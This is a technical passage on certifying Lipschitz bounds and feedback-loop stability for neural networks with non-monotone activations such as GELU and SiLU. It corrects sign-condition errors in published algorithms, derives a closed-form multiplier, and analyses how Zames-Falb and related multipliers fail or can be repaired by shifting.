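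ReLU's multiplier of 2 is also valid for GELU, but it gives a bound of 1.302, about 15% above the exact value. For hard-swish, a multiplier of 2 is outside the feasible range, so it gives no bound. At the best multiplier, GELU uses about 20% of the top-left entry's margin and SiLU about 17%.

Neurons that receive the same input share one margin. For slopes in [0, 1], the two-neuron network f(x) = φ(2x + b₁) - φ(x + b₂) had a certified bound of 2, with multipliers 2 and 4 in the earlier scaling. With GELU's slopes, the best multipliers are about 1.90 and 3.80, which together use about 29% of the margin, and the bound rises to 2.387. The network reaches this slope with the worst biases, so the repaired certificate gives the smallest bound that holds for all biases.

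The best multiplier changes even when the slope interval narrows. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* includes a theorem that narrower slope intervals never worsen the best available bound. The theorem is correct when every neuron has its own multiplier, because some multiple of the narrower interval's constraint always implies the wider one's. But its proof wrongly claims that the bound improves for every fixed choice of multipliers. With one neuron and λ = 2, narrowing the interval from [0, 1] to [0.4, 1] raises the bound from 1 to about 1.05. Changing the multiplier to its new best value, 3.33, brings the bound back to 1.

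### Solving the inequality one layer at a time

The LipSDP matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so it becomes very large for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, estimate that solving LipSDP for n hidden layers of m neurons takes time proportional to n⁴m⁴. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the nonzero blocks of the matrix lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. Such a matrix is positive definite exactly when a sequence of much smaller matrices, one per layer, are all positive definite, so *ECLipsE* works with the smaller matrices instead.

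With general slopes, the sequence starts from M₀ = I and repeats two steps for each hidden layer:

$$X_{i-1}=M_{i-1}+\alpha\beta\,W_i^\top\Lambda_iW_i$$

$$M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac{(\alpha+\beta)^2}{4}\,\Lambda_iW_iX_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\Lambda_i$$

Every X and every M must be positive definite. The final bound is

$$L=\sqrt{\sigma_{\max}\!\left(W_NM_{N-1}^{-1}W_N^\top\right)}$$

where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

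The matrix M_i has a direct meaning. For any two inputs it satisfies ‖Δz₀‖² ≥ Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i, so it limits how far the outputs of layer i can move for a given change in the input. A larger M_i is a tighter limit. It follows that

$$\sigma_i=\sigma_{\max}\!\left(W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\right)$$

is the square of a certified Lipschitz bound from the network's input to the pre-activations of layer i. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* calls M_i the messenger matrix, because it is the only thing the next layer needs to know about the earlier ones.

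Xu and Sivaranjani give two ways to choose Λ_i as the calculation moves through the network. The more accurate algorithm, ECLipsE, solves a small semidefinite program at each layer. It finds the multipliers and the largest number c for which M_i - cW_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} remains positive, which makes σ_{i+1} = 1/c as small as possible. It looks only one layer ahead, so the result can be looser than solving the whole inequality at once. The faster algorithm, ECLipsE-Fast, uses the same multiplier for every neuron in a layer and ignores the next weight matrix. It sets

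$$\lambda_i=\frac{2}{\sigma_i}$$

which makes the smallest eigenvalue of M_i as large as possible, namely 1/σ_i. For a single ReLU neuron with weight 1 this is the multiplier 2 found above.

The running time grows as nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. On a 50-layer network with 1,000 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds, while ECLipsE already exceeded the 30-minute limit at a width of 300. Both lose some accuracy. For one random ReLU network with 25 layers of 60 neurons, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports bounds of 7.9 from LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron (417 seconds), 34 from ECLipsE (44 seconds) and 270 from ECLipsE-Fast (0.05 seconds). The product of the layer norms was about 107,000.

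A small example shows where these differences come from. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, with inputs x₁ and x₂/2 plus biases, and the next layer reads only the second neuron. Over all biases, the network's true Lipschitz constant is β/2. The table gives the bound from each choice of multipliers, using the correct slopes for each activation.

| Method | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 1 | 1.129 |
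| One multiplier per layer, ignoring the next layer | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Best single multiplier for the layer | 0.577 | 0.692 |
| One multiplier per neuron | 0.500 | 0.564 |

The second neuron would allow a larger multiplier, but the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, limits the shared one. This limit is lower for GELU, at 2.53 instead of 4. With separate multipliers the bound is exact for both activations.

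Xu and Sivaranjani state LipSDP for a general interval [α, β] but restrict their two algorithms to [0, 1], the interval they give for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ELU. This removes the αβ term from the recursion, so X_{i-1} = M_{i-1}. Applied to a GELU network, the published algorithms can return a number below the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, in a chain of ten GELU neurons with weights of 1 and biases that put every pre-activation at √2 for some input, the slope at that input is 1.129¹⁰, about 3.36, but both algorithms return 1.

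### Why the sign condition appears

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* restores the general slopes and allows each neuron its own interval, a change motivated partly by SiLU. Its algorithm has three versions. The Acc version solves a small semidefinite program for one multiplier per neuron, and the Fast version does the same with one multiplier per layer. The CF version uses a closed formula instead of a solver.

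The CF formula requires that α and β not have opposite signs for any neuron. The αβ term is then zero or positive, so X_{i-1} is at least as large as M_{i-1} and the algorithm can safely leave the term out. It does this by widening the interval until one end is zero. For example, [0.01, 1] becomes [0, 1], and the multiplier is then 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, as in ECLipsE-Fast. An interval such as [-0.129, 1.129] contains zero in its interior, so widening it cannot move an end to zero.

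The same condition appears in the theorem that guarantees a solution at every step. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* calls it "a very mild assumption" and says that all commonly used activation functions satisfy it, listing ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, ELU and leaky ReLU. The list omits SiLU, which the paper names earlier, and both GELU and SiLU violate the condition over their full range. Knowing a neuron's input range can help, because the slopes all have the same sign if the range lies entirely on one side of the activation's minimum. However, a single neuron whose range contains the minimum is enough to violate the condition.

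None of the experiments shows how the algorithms perform when α is negative. The small random networks use ReLU, the tests with shrinking input regions use leaky ReLU, and the large random networks and the digit classifiers use ELU.

The paper also gives the wrong p and m for leaky ReLU, which matters to anyone coding the general version. It defines p = αβ and m = (α + β)/2, so slopes γ and 1 should give p = γ and m = (1 + γ)/2, but it lists p = (γ + 1)/2 and m = (1 + γ²)/2.

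The theorem needs the condition because its proof chooses each layer's multiplier as if the αβ term were absent, then adds the term back. Adding a nonnegative matrix preserves the matrix inequality, but if α is negative and β is positive, the added matrix is negative and the argument fails.

However, the conclusion for the two semidefinite programs is still true. If M_{i-1} is positive definite and Λ_i = λI with λ small enough, then X_{i-1} stays positive definite, because it differs from M_{i-1} by a term proportional to λ. M_i is also positive definite, because it equals λI minus a term proportional to λ². Choosing c small enough then gives a feasible solution. The argument also works when the neurons have different slope intervals, so the Acc and Fast versions always have a solution in exact arithmetic, whatever the signs of the slopes.

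The proof that the resulting bounds are valid also needs no sign condition. It uses the slope constraints and the positivity of X_{i-1} and M_i, and the semidefinite programs enforce that positivity directly. In practice, numerical solvers sometimes return a point that narrowly violates the constraints. Both versions then fall back on the CF formula, either directly or as one of the alternatives, but this fallback is not available for a GELU network.

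### A closed form for slopes of mixed sign

The semidefinite programs show that the sign condition isn't necessary, but they don't give a formula to replace CF. The derivation below is our own. It assumes that all neurons in a layer share one interval [α, β] with α < β and α + β > 0, and that M_{i-1} is positive definite.

Write W for W_i, M for M_{i-1}, and Λ_i = λI. Let G = WM⁻¹Wᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue is σ_i. When X_{i-1} is positive definite, a standard matrix identity gives

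$$WX_{i-1}^{-1}W^\top=G\,(I+\alpha\beta\lambda G)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side depends only on G, so M_i has the same eigenvectors as G. For each eigenvalue μ of G, the corresponding eigenvalue of M_i is

$$\lambda-\frac{(\alpha+\beta)^2\lambda^2\mu}{4(1+\alpha\beta\lambda\mu)}$$

This expression decreases as μ grows, so the smallest eigenvalue of M_i belongs to μ = σ_i. Setting λ = s/σ_i turns it into h(s)/σ_i, where h is the function from the one-neuron example. The layer's problem is therefore the same as the single neuron's, and the best choice is again

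$$\lambda_i=\frac{s}{\sigma_i},\qquad s=\frac{2}{\beta(\beta-\alpha)}$$

When α + β = 1 and α is negative, as for GELU and SiLU, another way to write the constant is

$$s=\frac{1-\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}}{|\alpha\beta|}$$

It is about 1.41 for GELU and 1.52 for SiLU. The first form also covers ReLU and Mish. The second form does not, because it gives 0/0 for ReLU and Mish's slopes do not sum to 1.

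Two conditions remain to check. When α is negative, the smallest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ᐟ²X_{i-1}M⁻¹ᐟ² is 1 + αβs = (α + β)/(β - α), which is positive. The smallest eigenvalue of M_i is h(s)/σ_i = 1/(β²σ_i), which is also positive. Since M₀ is the identity, every step is feasible by induction, and no semidefinite program is needed.

The formula also limits how loose the result can be. Because the smallest eigenvalue of M_i is 1/(β²σ_i), the next value σ_{i+1} is at most β²‖W_{i+1}‖²σ_i. Applying this at every layer gives

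$$L\le\beta^{\,N-1}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\|W_i\|$$

so the closed form is never worse than the product bound with the correct β for each activation. It is usually better, because M_i is larger than its smallest eigenvalue in the other directions. In the two-neuron layer above, the GELU bound of 0.885 comes from this formula and the product bound is 1.129.

The value of s affects only how tight the bound is. Every λ between 0 and 4/((β - α)²σ_i) gives a positive definite M_i and a valid bound. The value used for ReLU, 2/σ_i, falls inside this range for GELU and SiLU. An existing ECLipsE-Fast program would give valid bounds for these activations if it kept its old multipliers and included the αβ term when computing M_i.

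The old multipliers would make the bound somewhat less accurate, and the loss compounds with depth. For the chain of ten GELU neurons, they give a bound of about 14.0, while the new formula gives the exact value of 3.36. For hard-swish, the old multipliers would fail at the first layer, because the limit is 1/σ_i.

The slopes need more care than the multiplier, so the program should use the outward-rounded slopes to compute M_i. It should also test the final matrices for positive eigenvalues, with a margin for rounding error.

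The derivation doesn't extend directly to layers whose neurons have different slope intervals. The slope bounds then form diagonal matrices that generally don't share eigenvectors with G, so the problem no longer reduces to one number. The simplest fix is to use one interval that contains every neuron's interval, widened if necessary so that α + β is positive. The bound stays valid, but a single neuron with GELU's full slope range removes the benefit of narrower intervals elsewhere in its layer. The semidefinite versions can use each neuron's own interval.

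## Classical stability multipliers that need a monotone function

The Lipschitz certificate allows a negative lower slope because each multiplier belongs to one neuron and weights a constraint that holds at every instant. Control theory has stronger multipliers for proving that a feedback loop is stable. They relate a neuron's output to its input at other times, or to the inputs of other neurons, and their proofs assume a monotone activation. GELU and SiLU aren't monotone, so these proofs don't apply to them directly. A change of variables repairs most of the proofs, with a drawback that depends on the loop.

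### The feedback loop

The standard setting is a linear system G in negative feedback with an activation φ:

$$u = r - Gy,\qquad y = \phi(u)$$

The signals r, u and y vary over time. G has memory, so its output can depend on past values of y, while φ acts only on the current value of u. Control theorists call this loop a Lur'e system. G is stable on its own. The loop is stable if every external signal r with finite energy produces signals u and y with finite energy.

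The tests below use the frequency response G(jω), a complex number that gives the amplification and phase shift of a sine wave with frequency ω. The discrete-time equivalent is G(z) for complex z with |z| = 1. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, and Khong and Su (2020), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators*, use positive feedback, so their G is the negative of the G used here.

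### Tests that need only a sector

The circle criterion applies to any function in a sector [0, k]. It proves stability if, with some margin,

$$1 + k\,\mathrm{Re}\,G(j\omega) > 0 \quad\text{for all } \omega$$

The proof sums the sector inequality y(u - y/k) ≥ 0 over time and does not compare two different inputs. GELU and SiLU lie in the sector [0, 1], so the criterion applies to them with k = 1, as it does to ReLU.

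The Popov criterion adds a free number q ≥ 0 and requires

$$\mathrm{Re}\big[(1 + j\omega q)\,G(j\omega)\big] > -\frac1k$$

The extra term in the Popov criterion comes from the integral of the activation, F(u) = ∫₀ᵘ φ(x) dx. When u changes smoothly, the integral of φ(u) times the rate of change of u equals the final value of F minus its initial value. If the loop starts at u = 0, this difference cannot be negative, because any function in the sector [0, k] has F ≥ 0. For GELU, F rises from 0 to 1/4 as u goes from 0 to minus infinity, and it grows without limit for positive u. GELU's dip doesn't affect the argument, which uses the sign of φ but not its slope. The criterion does require φ to stay the same over time.

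The loop with G = K/(s + 1)³ shows how much the extra term can help. The smallest real part of G(jω) is -K/4, so the circle criterion proves stability for K < 4. The Popov criterion with q = 1 proves it for K < 8. The linear function φ(u) = u belongs to the sector and makes this loop unstable at K = 8, so no test for the whole sector can give a larger bound. Both results hold for GELU, SiLU and ReLU.

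### Zames-Falb multipliers

Turner points out that sector tests are often conservative because they must hold for every function in the sector. Zames-Falb multipliers reduce the conservatism by using slope information as well. In discrete time such a multiplier is a filter

$$M(z) = 1 - \sum_{i\ne0} h_i z^{-i},\qquad h_i \ge 0,\qquad \sum_i h_i < 1$$

The index i can be positive or negative, so the filter may look forwards as well as backwards in time. For a function with slopes in [0, k], the loop is stable if some filter of this form satisfies

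$$\mathrm{Re}\big[M(z)\,(1 + kG(z))\big] > 0 \quad\text{for all } |z| = 1$$

Setting M = 1 recovers the circle criterion. Other choices of M change the phase of the product and can make its real part positive at frequencies where the circle criterion fails. If φ is odd, meaning φ(-u) = -φ(u), the h_i may also be negative, but ReLU, GELU and SiLU are not odd.

The test rests on an inequality between a signal and its delayed copies:

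$$\sum_k u_k\,\phi(u_k) \;\ge\; \sum_k u_{k-i}\,\phi(u_k) \quad\text{for every shift } i$$

Turner proves the continuous-time version from the area function F. If φ is monotone, F is convex, so it lies above all its tangents. For any two inputs a and b this gives

$$(a-b)\,\phi(a) \ge F(a) - F(b)$$

We set a = u_k and b = u_{k-i} and sum over all times. The right-hand side sums to zero because each value of F appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the inequality follows.

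GELU's area function is not convex. With a = -0.75 and b = -2, the left side of the tangent inequality is about -0.212 and the right side is about -0.143. Now let u alternate between -2 and -0.75. GELU(-2) is about -0.0455 and GELU(-0.75) is about -0.1700, so over one period

$$\sum (u_k-u_{k-1})\,\phi(u_k) = 1.25\times(-0.1700) + (-1.25)\times(-0.0455) \approx -0.156$$

Monotonicity would make this sum nonnegative. Without it, even a signal with only two nonzero values can make the sum negative. If u is -2 at one time step, -0.75 at the next, and zero at all other times, the sum is about -0.121.

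GELU violates the Zames-Falb constraint for any positive weight h_i, however small. Let u be -N at one moment, -0.75 at a moment i steps later, and zero otherwise. For large N, GELU(-N) is almost zero, so the undelayed sum is about 0.75 × 0.170, while the delayed sum is about 0.170N. The constraint therefore fails once N exceeds about 0.75/h_i. Since this holds at every delay i, the only Zames-Falb multiplier valid for unshifted GELU is a constant. The same argument works for SiLU, whose output also decays to zero for large negative inputs.

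Khong and Su prove that, in continuous time, a memoryless function that satisfies all the Zames-Falb constraints must be monotone. Their proof also uses a signal that alternates between two inputs, where the function is lower at the larger input. *Stability-certified reinforcement learning* (2018) notes that the Zames-Falb constraint requires a lower slope bound of at least zero, and uses gradient bounds to develop a different quadratic constraint that covers non-monotone functions.

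Some tests not named after Zames and Falb also rely on monotonicity. *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers* (Wang, Carrasco and Heath, 2017) states the off-axis circle criterion for a monotonically increasing function and lists the Tsypkin criterion among the discrete-time tests. The Tsypkin criterion is the counterpart of Popov's, with 1 + q(1 - z⁻¹) in place of 1 + jωq, and its proof needs the sum above to be nonnegative. A discrete signal jumps from one value to the next, so the proof can't use the integral that makes Popov's argument work for non-monotone functions.

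The slope bound repairs the discrete-time argument directly. If φ has slopes of at least α, with α negative, F can fall below its tangent only by a limited amount:

$$(a-b)\,\phi(a) \ge F(a)-F(b)-\tfrac{|\alpha|}{2}(a-b)^2$$

For GELU the correction is about 0.0645(a - b)². Over one period of the alternating signal it adds about 0.201 to the sum of -0.156, which makes the total positive. Combining the corrected inequality with the sector [0, 1] gives the test

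$$1+\mathrm{Re}\big[(1+q(1-z^{-1}))\,G(z)\big] \;>\; \tfrac{q|\alpha|}{2}\,\big|(1-z^{-1})\,G(z)\big|^2$$

Every term with q vanishes at z = 1, which corresponds to constant signals. The negative slope therefore adds no condition on the loop's steady-state gain, unlike in the more general repair.

### The shift

The general repair is to write φ(u) = αu + ψ(u) and move αu into the linear part. The remainder ψ has slopes in [0, β - α], so it is monotone. For GELU its largest slope is about 1.258, and for SiLU about 1.200. Substituting into the loop gives

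$$(1+\alpha G)\,u = r - G\,\psi(u)$$

so the remainder is in feedback with the new linear system G/(1 + αG). Applying the Zames-Falb test with k = β - α, and using

$$1 + (\beta-\alpha)\frac{G}{1+\alpha G} = \frac{1+\beta G}{1+\alpha G}$$

the stability condition becomes

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[M\,\frac{1+\beta G}{1+\alpha G}\right] > 0$$

The new linear system must also be stable, which means that the original loop must be stable when a constant gain α replaces the activation. A negative α reverses the sign of the feedback, so a loop with high steady-state gain can fail this requirement.

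Khong and Su derive an equivalent frequency condition without the shift, and they also assume that the loop with the lowest gain is stable. They state the result for lower slopes of zero or more. Their proof starts from operators whose input and output never have a negative product over time. This class excludes negative constant gains, so GELU needs the shift argument.

For the constraints used in LipSDP, shifting makes no difference. With Δψ = Δy - αΔx, the constraint on the monotone remainder is

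$$\Delta\psi\,\big((\beta-\alpha)\Delta x-\Delta\psi\big) = (\Delta y-\alpha\Delta x)(\beta\Delta x-\Delta y)$$

The right-hand side is the original constraint on φ. With a diagonal matrix of constant multipliers, the matrix inequality before the shift therefore has a solution exactly when the one after the shift does. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) uses the unshifted form, with diagonal weights and slope limits of any sign. It also defines two classes of activation, one with slopes in [0, 1] and one with slopes in [-1, 1]. GELU belongs to neither because its largest slope exceeds 1, but GELU divided by 1.129 belongs to the wider class.

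### The cost on a first-order loop

Take G = 10/(s + 1), which has a steady-state gain of 10. If x is the output of G, the loop is

$$\dot x = -x + 10\,\phi(u),\qquad u = r - x$$

The real part of G(jω) is 10/(1 + ω²), which is always positive, so the circle criterion proves that the origin is stable for GELU. Stability also follows directly from the equation, which becomes dx/dt = -x(1 + 10Φ(-x)) when r = 0. The bracket is always greater than 1, so x decays at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ.

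The slope test fails because it must cover every function with slopes in [-0.1289, 1.1289]. One of these is the constant gain -0.1289, which gives dx/dt = 0.289x, so x grows. Even a constant gain of -0.1 is enough to lose stability, because the two terms cancel and x stays wherever it starts. No choice of M can make the test succeed, because the functions it must cover include some that make the loop unstable.

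This failure would be a false alarm if we only wanted to know about the origin, but it is correct for a stronger property. A loop is incrementally stable if two copies with the same input and different starting states always converge to each other. Suppose r is constant. Any equilibrium satisfies

$$u + 10\,\phi(u) = r$$

For a monotone activation, u + 10φ(u) = r has exactly one solution because the left side increases with u. For GELU the slope of the left side is 1 + 10φ'(u), which drops to -0.289 at u = -√2, so the loop has three equilibria for every r between about -2.593 and -2.445. At r = -2.5 they are at u ≈ -2.18, -1.51 and -0.81. The middle one is unstable and the other two are stable, so two copies of the loop can settle at activation outputs of about -0.032 and -0.169 under the same input. A bias inside the neuron has the same effect as a constant r.

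The slope test requires stability around every equilibrium that a constant input can create. An activation's slope interval, unlike its sector, doesn't depend on the equilibrium it is measured from. GELU's slope is -0.1289 at the equilibrium u = -√2, so the test must include that constant gain. For GELU, steady-state gains above 1/0.1289, or about 7.76, fail the test. The limit for SiLU is about 10.02, so the same loop passes with SiLU, though the shifted linear system is very close to instability.

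The Popov criterion proved stability of the origin for K/(s + 1)³ up to K = 8. A slope test cannot go beyond K ≈ 7.09, because it must include the gain 1.129, which destabilises the loop there. Slope constraints therefore do not always improve on sector constraints, since GELU's slope interval contains linear gains that its sector excludes. An analyst who only needs stability of the origin can combine the sector constraint with the shifted constraints, using a separate weight on each.

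Constant inputs can also destabilise loops with monotone activations. Heath, Carrasco and Altshuller (2020), in *Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds*, analyse a discrete-time loop with G(z) = (2z + 0.92)/(z(z - 0.5)) and a function that clips its input to [-1, 1]. The loop settles with a steady input of -1 but enters a cycle that repeats every three steps with a steady input of 2.1. The clipping function is odd, but not when measured from a nonzero equilibrium, which rules out some of the multipliers that proved stability at zero. Their test guarantees stability for steady inputs up to about 1.295 in magnitude, and a known cycle appears at 1.55.

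### Functions between monotone bounds

The full shift demands stability at gain α even when the analyst cares only about the origin. Another approach is to keep the non-monotone function and use smaller multipliers. Heath and colleagues do this for any function that lies between two monotone functions, with all three passing through zero. They define A as the smallest number for which the outer bound is nowhere more than A times the inner bound. A monotone function is its own bound on both sides and has A = 1. If A is finite, every delayed copy of the input satisfies

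$$\int u(t+\tau)\,y(t)\,dt \;\le\; A\int u(t)\,y(t)\,dt$$

The proof splits u and y into positive and negative parts. Products of parts with opposite signs can only lower the left side, so they can be dropped. The proof then replaces y by the outer bound, which is at most A times the inner bound, and applies the ordinary inequality for monotone functions to the inner bound. The inner bound is no larger than y in absolute value, so y can replace it on the right.

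A multiplier M = 1 - H, where H has nonnegative weights h, is then valid if A times the sum of h is below 1. When A = 1, this is the Zames-Falb condition. For negative weights, Heath and colleagues use a second ratio B, which compares odd monotone bounds. The theorem doesn't require the activation to be a single-valued function, so it also covers time-varying and hysteretic components.

Two earlier results are special cases. Rantzer (2001) studied a friction model in which the force can exceed its steady value by a fraction δ, and required (1 + δ) times the total absolute weight to stay below 1. Materassi and Salapaka (2011) considered functions within a fraction D of an odd monotone curve and required the total weight to stay below (1 - D)²/(1 + D)². Heath and colleagues raise this limit to (1 - D)/(1 + D), which Altshuller had noted without proof in 2013. With D = 0.1, the allowed weight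 rises from 0.669 to 0.818.

Neither GELU nor SiLU has a finite A. At negative inputs φ(u) is negative, and the inner monotone bound can be no larger in size than |φ(u)|. Because this bound is monotone and passes through zero, its size cannot shrink as u moves further left. But |φ(u)| decays to zero as u goes to minus infinity, so the inner bound must be zero at every negative input. The outer bound must be at least |φ(u)| in size, which is positive, so it cannot be a finite multiple of the inner bound. This agrees with the result from the two-pulse signal, which ruled out every nonconstant multiplier for the unshifted function.

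A partial shift, φ(u) = -cu + ψ(u) with 0 < c < |α|, solves this problem. The remainder ψ still decreases over part of its domain, but |ψ(u)| is at least c|u|, so ψ no longer decays to zero. For negative inputs, |ψ(u)| = |φ(u)| + c|u|. As u moves away from zero, this rises to a local maximum, falls to a local minimum and then keeps rising. The smallest A is the ratio of the local maximum to the local minimum, and both occur where φ'(u) = -c.

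For GELU with c = 0.05, these points are u ≈ -0.883 and u ≈ -2.349, where the magnitudes are about 0.2107 and 0.1396, so A ≈ 1.51. The values below were calculated directly. The last column gives the steady-state gain below which the loop K/(s + 1) remains stable with a constant gain of -c.

| Shift c | A for GELU | Total weight of h must stay below (GELU) | A for SiLU | K must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
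| 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite | no limit |
| 0.02 | 2.94 | 0.34 | 2.31 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 1.28 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.129 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.75 |

For GELU, a shift of 0.05 keeps about two-thirds of the multiplier weight and allows more than twice the steady-state gain that the full shift allows. The loop 10/(s + 1) passes with any shift c below 0.1. This shows only that the origin is stable, and nothing stronger could be true for this loop.

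To include the upper slope limit, we can transform the loop a second time, replacing the input u with u - ψ(u)/k, where k is slightly above β + c. Heath and colleagues warn that such transformations can increase A and B. In one of their examples, the function lies between lines of slope 0.5 and 0.6 outside a dead zone, and A grows from 1.2 to 1.5. Even with the larger A, their theorem proves the loop stable, while the circle criterion fails.

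For GELU the second transformation need not increase A. GELU is single-valued and the slope of ψ stays below k, so the transformed input increases whenever u does. The outputs stay the same and keep their order along the curve, so bounds drawn after the transformation have the same ratio. The stability condition is then

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[M\,\frac{1+\beta G}{1-cG}\right]>0$$

with A times the total of h below 1 and the loop stable at gain -c. B behaves much worse. After the full shift, GELU's B is β/|α|, about 8.8, and the second transformation squares it to about 77. Weights of the other sign are therefore almost useless for GELU.

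### Several neurons with the same activation

A network has many neurons, and usually all of them use the same function. D'Amato and co-authors (2001) and Kulkarni and Safonov (2002) studied multipliers that exploit this repetition. The multiplier becomes a full matrix M, so the analysis can relate the output of one neuron to the input of another. The matrix must be doubly hyperdominant: its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative, and every row and every column has a nonnegative sum. If ζ is the vector of inputs, a monotone function with φ(0) = 0 satisfies

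$$\zeta^\top M\,\phi(\zeta) \ge 0$$

These multipliers need a monotone function because its inputs and outputs have the same order, and the sum of the products of paired entries from two lists is largest when both lists have the same order. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) shows that, in discrete time, the constraints from doubly hyperdominant matrices characterise monotone functions exactly. The rows and columns of these matrices correspond to moments in time in that setting, and to neurons in a network layer.

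The smallest useful example has two neurons and a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and -1 elsewhere, which gives the constraint (ζ₁ - ζ₂)(φ(ζ₁) - φ(ζ₂)) ≥ 0. For GELU with inputs of -2 and -0.75, the left side is again -0.156, so two neurons at one moment violate the constraint in the same way as one neuron at two moments.

The shift restores these multipliers. Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2024), in *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems*, state a lemma by Fetzer and Scherer (2017) that allows any slope interval [α, β] with α ≤ 0 ≤ β:

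$$\big(\beta\zeta-\phi(\zeta)\big)^\top M\,\big(\phi(\zeta)-\alpha\zeta\big)\ge0$$

Both brackets are nondecreasing functions of ζ, so the sorted-list argument applies again. In the two-neuron example, the expression is about +0.056 with GELU's slope bounds and about -0.171 with the bounds 0 and 1. With a diagonal M, the constraint splits into one term per neuron, so the neurons may have different activation functions. Off-diagonal entries require the neurons to share one function, so they cannot couple a GELU neuron to a SiLU neuron.

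The negative slope also changes the stability inequality. For a discrete-time system with state matrix A_G and output matrix C, Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, show that the top-left block must satisfy

$$A_G^\top P A_G - P - \alpha\beta\,C^\top(M+M^\top)C \prec 0$$

where P is the matrix of a quadratic energy function. For ReLU the last term vanishes, and a suitable P exists whenever the linear part is stable. For GELU the term is about +0.146 Cᵀ(M + Mᵀ)C, which has no negative eigenvalue for a doubly hyperdominant M. It uses up some of the margin, just as the αβ term does in the Lipschitz inequality.

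If the solver finds no solution, the loop may still be stable. In both papers, Gyotoku and colleagues look for a definite answer in the dual problem, which has a solution exactly when the original has none. If the dual solution has rank one (with an extra sign condition in discrete time), they can construct a function in the assumed class that destabilises the loop. In a continuous-time example with two states and four neurons, this function gives the loop a second equilibrium, so a trajectory that starts there does not converge to the origin, although one from another starting point does. They prove the rank-one result only for slopes in [0, 1]. Extending it to GELU's interval would show that no test based on slopes alone could certify such a loop, but not that GELU itself makes the loop unstable, because the constructed function need not be GELU.

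*Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) also starts with functions whose slopes lie in [0, 1], using a static constraint for repeated functions and a dynamic constraint of Zames-Falb type. Dividing the shifted remainder of GELU by β - α gives a function that satisfies the assumptions of both constraints. The paper's new constraint builds on these two but is specific to ReLU, so it does not apply to GELU.

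### Why LipSDP cannot couple neurons

Full-matrix multipliers also require the neurons they couple to apply the same function to inputs measured from the same point. Biases can break this requirement by giving neurons equilibria at different pre-activations. The functions that govern small departures from those equilibria then differ, and a constraint that couples the neurons can be false. This problem affects ReLU and tanh as well as GELU, and the shift does not fix it.

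Coupling such neurons is the error that Pauli and colleagues found in the original LipSDP. One of their counterexamples is a network with two tanh neurons,

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)+\tanh(1-x)-0.5$$

which approximates cos x between -π/2 and π/2 to within about 0.084, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The coupled program accepts any positive bound, however small. Both neurons have the same input weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount, and the coupled constraint then forces their outputs to change by the same amount. The network's output depends on the difference between those changes, so the program concludes that it never moves. In reality the neurons have different biases, sit on different parts of the tanh curve and respond differently.

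Pauli and colleagues also give a counterexample for ReLU. One neuron's input rises from -1.5 to 0 while its output stays at 0. The other neuron's input and output both rise from 0 to 1. The neuron with the larger input change therefore has the smaller output change. The paper gives the value of the coupled expression as -2, but it is -3 with the stated numbers. Either value disproves the constraint, which requires the expression to be nonnegative.

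Zames-Falb multipliers with delays do not apply to differences between trajectories. The same numbers give a counterexample when taken as two time steps of one neuron. If the input difference alternates between 1.5 and 1 while the output difference alternates between 0 and 1, the sum of (Δu_k - Δu_{k-1})Δy_k over a period is -0.5, even though ReLU is monotone. So a shifted test with a nonconstant M can prove that the equilibrium for each constant input is stable, but this type of argument needs a constant M to prove that two trajectories converge under a changing input.

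A valid coupling between neurons has to compare their actual inputs, as in (v₁ - v₂)(φ(v₁) - φ(v₂)), with the shift for GELU or SiLU. Since v₁ - v₂ includes the difference between the two biases, a Lipschitz certificate that uses such a term is valid only for the biases used to compute it, unlike the diagonal version.

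## Network layers and equilibrium models that need a monotone activation

Lipschitz certificates and stability tests apply to a network after training. Some architectures instead guarantee a bound for any weights that training produces. Several of these need an activation with slopes in [0, 1] and lose their guarantee with GELU or SiLU.

### Residual layers that never expand distances

A residual layer adds a correction to its own input. The triangle inequality bounds its Lipschitz constant only by 1 plus the constant of the correction, so a stack of such layers can have a very large bound. One special form does much better:

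$$z = x - h\,W\sigma(W^\top x+b)$$

The same matrix W appears on both sides of the activation σ, and h is a positive step size. We scale W so that its largest singular value, ‖W‖, is 1.

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) derives this layer from gradient descent. If σ never decreases, then Wσ(Wᵀx + b) is the gradient of a convex function. Two points that both follow the negative gradient of a convex function never move farther apart. A short enough finite step preserves this property, and their convex potential layer uses the longest step allowed, h = 2.

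The limit on h follows from the chord slopes. For two inputs that differ by Δx, the outputs differ by (I - hWDWᵀ)Δx, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's chord slope. If the slopes lie in [0, 1], the eigenvalues of WDWᵀ do too, so those of I - hWDWᵀ lie between 1 - h and 1. Their absolute values are at most 1 if h ≤ 2.

With a negative α, the eigenvalues of WDWᵀ can be as low as α, and the worst-case factor becomes

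$$\max(1-h\alpha,\; h\beta-1)$$

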